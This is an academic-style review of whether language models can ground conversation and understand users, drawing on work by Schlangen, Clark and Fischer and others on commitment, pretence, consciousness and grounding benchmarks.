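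Schlangen then adds a requirement about commitment rather than about what goes on inside the system. In benchmarks, a correct answer counts as a symptom of understanding, as a rash is a symptom of measles. In ordinary life, people treat it as a signal by which somebody takes on a commitment. If Bob says "m" when Ann tells him about Connie's job, and the next day asks why Connie isn't at her desk, Ann can complain that she told him. Schlangen doubts that commitment can ever be separated from human involvement. Schlangen ends by suggesting that language models may be able to *model* language understanding even though they can't understand language.

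Benotti and Blackburn also base their argument on commitment, but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They define common ground as the commitments that partners have agreed on, openly or tacitly, and say that neither partner can withdraw one without further negotiation. In their view, if a system negotiates what it means when its perception or memory fails, we have grounds for treating its words as meaningful.

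The systems they tried in 2020 failed this test. In a text adventure run by GPT-2, the player's purse held seven gold coins and then eighty-one. When the player asked how many there really were, the program described an inn instead of answering. The chatbot BlenderBot did slightly better. When the user said that "Blender" didn't mean the 3D software, it answered "Oh, I see". Two turns later, after the user had explained that Blender was a chatbot, it said it liked using Blender to make 3D models. Its "oh" had the form of an acceptance, but the correction had no lasting effect.

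Defining common ground by commitments makes the question about machines easier to investigate, because people can check whether a system keeps to what it has agreed. Lewis's definition has a similar advantage, since it concerns what people have reason to believe rather than what is in their minds. A chat transcript can serve as the basis for common ground, because the user can see it, the model receives it, and it shows who accepted what. A model that reliably updated its record of what the user had accepted, and acted on it, would serve most of the purposes that mutual belief serves between people. For example, it would use a short name when that was enough and explain again when it was not.

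Someone who thinks that minds are necessary can reply that only something that can hold beliefs can have reasons to believe. I think this reads Lewis and the grounding criterion correctly, but it doesn't change any result of the experiments with people, which measured choices, words and times. If we accept it, a user and a chatbot can have everything grounding requires except the chatbot's half of the mutual belief. At present, keeping track of what has been agreed is the more pressing problem. Chen and colleagues improved their agents' tracking by adding a separate record of agreements, without giving the agents beliefs.

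### Clark on pretending

Clark thinks that people who talk to machines are joining in a pretence. He proposed this in a 1999 paper on how people communicate with virtual partners, and developed it with the linguist Kerstin Fischer in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2023). Clark and Fischer compare a social robot to a hand puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy, because it is a physical object that depicts a character. People talk to the character while knowing that the object is a machine, and they hold its designers responsible for what it does.

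The four states can therefore describe either the character a chatbot plays or the software that produces it. When a chatbot writes "Oh, I see what you mean", the character has reached State 3, in the way that a character in a play may understand another. The software may or may not have extracted what the user meant, and that determines whether the user gets the right booking.

Commentators on the 2023 paper raised several objections. Bertram Malle and Xuan Zhao pointed out that Clark and Fischer move between two independent claims, that robots *are* only depictions of social agents and that people *think of* them as depictions. Elizabeth Goldman and colleagues reviewed studies in which infants and young children treated robots as social agents. It is hard to describe these children as knowingly taking part in a pretence. Some adults may not be pretending either. Connolly mentions users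 of the companion app Replika who reported feelings like grief when the company changed their chatbot's character.

Pretence also doesn't explain why such conversations succeed. Stone and Stojnić quote the columnist Ezra Klein, who gave GPT-5 his children's details and asked for a camp on two odd days. It found almost a dozen real camps, and his children are now enrolled in one. A ventriloquist can make a dummy recommend a camp, but someone has to know about the camp for the recommendation to work. No designer had heard of Klein's two odd days, so the program itself must have used what he told it. Clark and Fischer's theory describes how people approach such a conversation better than it explains what the machine contributes.

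### Understanding and consciousness

Most of these arguments don't depend on whether a machine is conscious. Clark and Schaefer's definitions don't mention experience, and Stone and Stojnić hold that a sentence can have meaning without any mental states. Sahlgren and Carlsson imagine a brain in a vat that has read everything ever written about painting, and ask whether it would learn anything new if it were given a body and a brush. They recognize that this question leads to the debate about subjective experience, which they recommend avoiding.

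Leighton does connect consciousness with responsibility, but not with conversation. A speaker must be conscious of herself as the one who made a commitment in order to own it, but she doesn't need that awareness to take part in a conversation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a weaker connection in a footnote, where they say that the intentions they require may be impossible to put into words but are not wholly inaccessible to consciousness in the way that digestion is. Piwek uses "caring" to mean sensitivity to how others assess what one says, though the word sounds like a feeling.

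A person could therefore accept that a model is in State 3 and deny that it is conscious. People are often conscious without being in State 3, as Bob was when he took "she" to mean Diane.

### Have the states ever served as a test?

No published study seems to score a language model by recording whether it stopped at state 0, 1, 2 or 3 for each utterance. A small study could easily have escaped notice, but none appears in the larger surveys. Chen and colleagues sorted 34 benchmarks by the kind of information they test. Twenty test whether a system recalls facts and events, and six test grounding within a conversation. None of their categories corresponds to the states.

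Some projects use similar scales for other purposes. *Towards Harnessing Large Language Models for Comprehension of Conversational Grounding* (2024) takes three categories from Clark and Schaefer (explicit grounding, implicit grounding and clarification) and has language models apply them to other people's dialogues. The *Emotion-sensitive Explanation Model* (2025) includes a hierarchy of grounding levels that a system would use to monitor whether a person is following an explanation. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) numbers its levels of comprehension from 0, based on how much a task demands. "Why is the sky blue?" is at Level 1 because it is easy to understand, whoever is listening.

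Researchers have instead tested language models through substitutes. They have counted clarification requests and acknowledgements and scored choices of baskets and tangrams, and Poelitz and colleagues had a person and a model solve a puzzle together. Separate speech tests measure whether a system notices that someone is addressing it and whether it transcribes the words correctly. The conversations with the assistant Aria came closest to combining these tests, but when a model answered wrongly, the scores couldn't show whether it had misheard the request or misunderstood it.
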